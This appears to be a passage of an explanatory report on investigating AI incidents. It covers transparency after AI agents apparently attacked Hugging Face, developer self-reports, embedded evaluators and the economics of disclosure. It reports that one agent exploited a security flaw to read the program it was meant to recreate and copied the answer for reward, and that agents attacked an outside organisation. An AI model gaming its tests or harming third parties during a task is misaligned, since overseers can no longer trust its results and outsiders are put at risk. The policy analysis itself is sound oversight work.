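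The computing credits are probably a smaller problem than the redactions. The investigators spent them on the investigation, so the credits were more like access to a company's facilities than a fee. If the investigators had refused them, they would have had to read fewer transcripts or find the money elsewhere.

The report is good evidence of what happened between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could check some of OpenAI's data against other data, and the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when it had cut the agents off. They had to take other things on trust, such as OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction, but this is weaker evidence than if they had collected the transcripts from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could establish very little about why the agents behaved as they did or how often other agents have done the same.

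### Reports that developers write about themselves

Most public information about AI models comes from their developers. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes how the developer tested the model and what faults it found. Risk reports cover the dangers of a company's models and the measures against them, and may include models the company uses only internally. The company chooses the tests, examples and wording.

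These documents can still be candid. Anthropic admitted that Claude Opus 5 may pass on a subagent's claims unchecked, which did not help sell the model. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident is a better example. In it, OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, which The Next Web calls the most uncomfortable finding. One agent had used a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward.

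OpenAI, which had the most to hide, disclosed a likely cause that the outside investigators had no mandate to look for. It could do this because it had the training records. But nobody outside the company has confirmed how often this cause occurred or how much it contributed to the attack, and readers can't tell what else the records contain. A company's report on itself is more convincing when the company admits something damaging than when it says it searched and found nothing.

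An outside auditor could make such a report more reliable by drawing a random sample of the runs behind a system card's main figures, recalculating the figures and publishing any differences. California's law also gives readers some protection, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

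### Evaluators who stay in the building

The August investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside auditors.

An embedded evaluator could see a problem while it is still small. If one had been at OpenAI in June, with access to the alerts and a right to raise concerns with the company's leaders, a second person would have reviewed the decision to continue the test. An evaluator who knows the company's systems would also discover sooner which data is missing. But someone who works beside a team every day may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass colleagues. A visiting auditor is less likely to do either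 but sees only what the company has prepared.

It isn't yet clear how far the companies have carried out either promise, and neither is legally enforceable. The eight items in the table above are a fair test of both. A company would show it is serious by publishing who the evaluators are, who pays them, which internal models and records they can open without asking, what they may publish over the company's objection, and what happens if the company wants to end the arrangement. The right to publish matters because an embedded evaluator without it is closer to an internal adviser.

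### Secrecy, security and the fear of punishment

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A full transcript of the Hugging Face attack would show others how to repeat it. Transcripts can also contain passwords and customers' messages. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. Published accounts of how investigators catch agents may also end up in later models' training data.

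Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary databases of AI incidents usually leave out the sensitive material that would explain the incidents, such as an agent's reasoning. They propose to separate what goes into an incident report from what developers and operators must keep and give investigators on request, such as the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

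For most incidents, it seems better to give different audiences different levels of detail. A regulator or auditor bound to secrecy could see everything, affected organisations could get the details they need to protect themselves, and the public could read a summary. Whoever writes the summary should state what they left out and why. California requires roughly this for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

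Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Other companies will have noticed. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company L in lost business and legal trouble. If it hides the incident, there is a chance p that the truth comes out, and then it pays L plus a penalty F for the concealment. Disclosure is cheaper if:

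L < p × (L + F), or p > L ÷ (L + F)

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If disclosure costs $10 million, a company concerned only with money would hide a single violation unless the chance of discovery is above 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. If confidential reporting cuts the cost of disclosure to $1 million, the threshold falls to 50%. A larger penalty for concealment would also lower the threshold, and legal protection for employees who speak up would make discovery more likely.

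The formula leaves out a good deal, including conscience and the extra damage to a company's reputation when others expose what it hid. But it suggests that regulators should punish concealing a failure much more severely than reporting it promptly and completely. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then report the same preventable failure every quarter without penalty. Regulators could instead reduce the penalty when a company reports early, unless it had ignored an earlier near-miss of the same kind.
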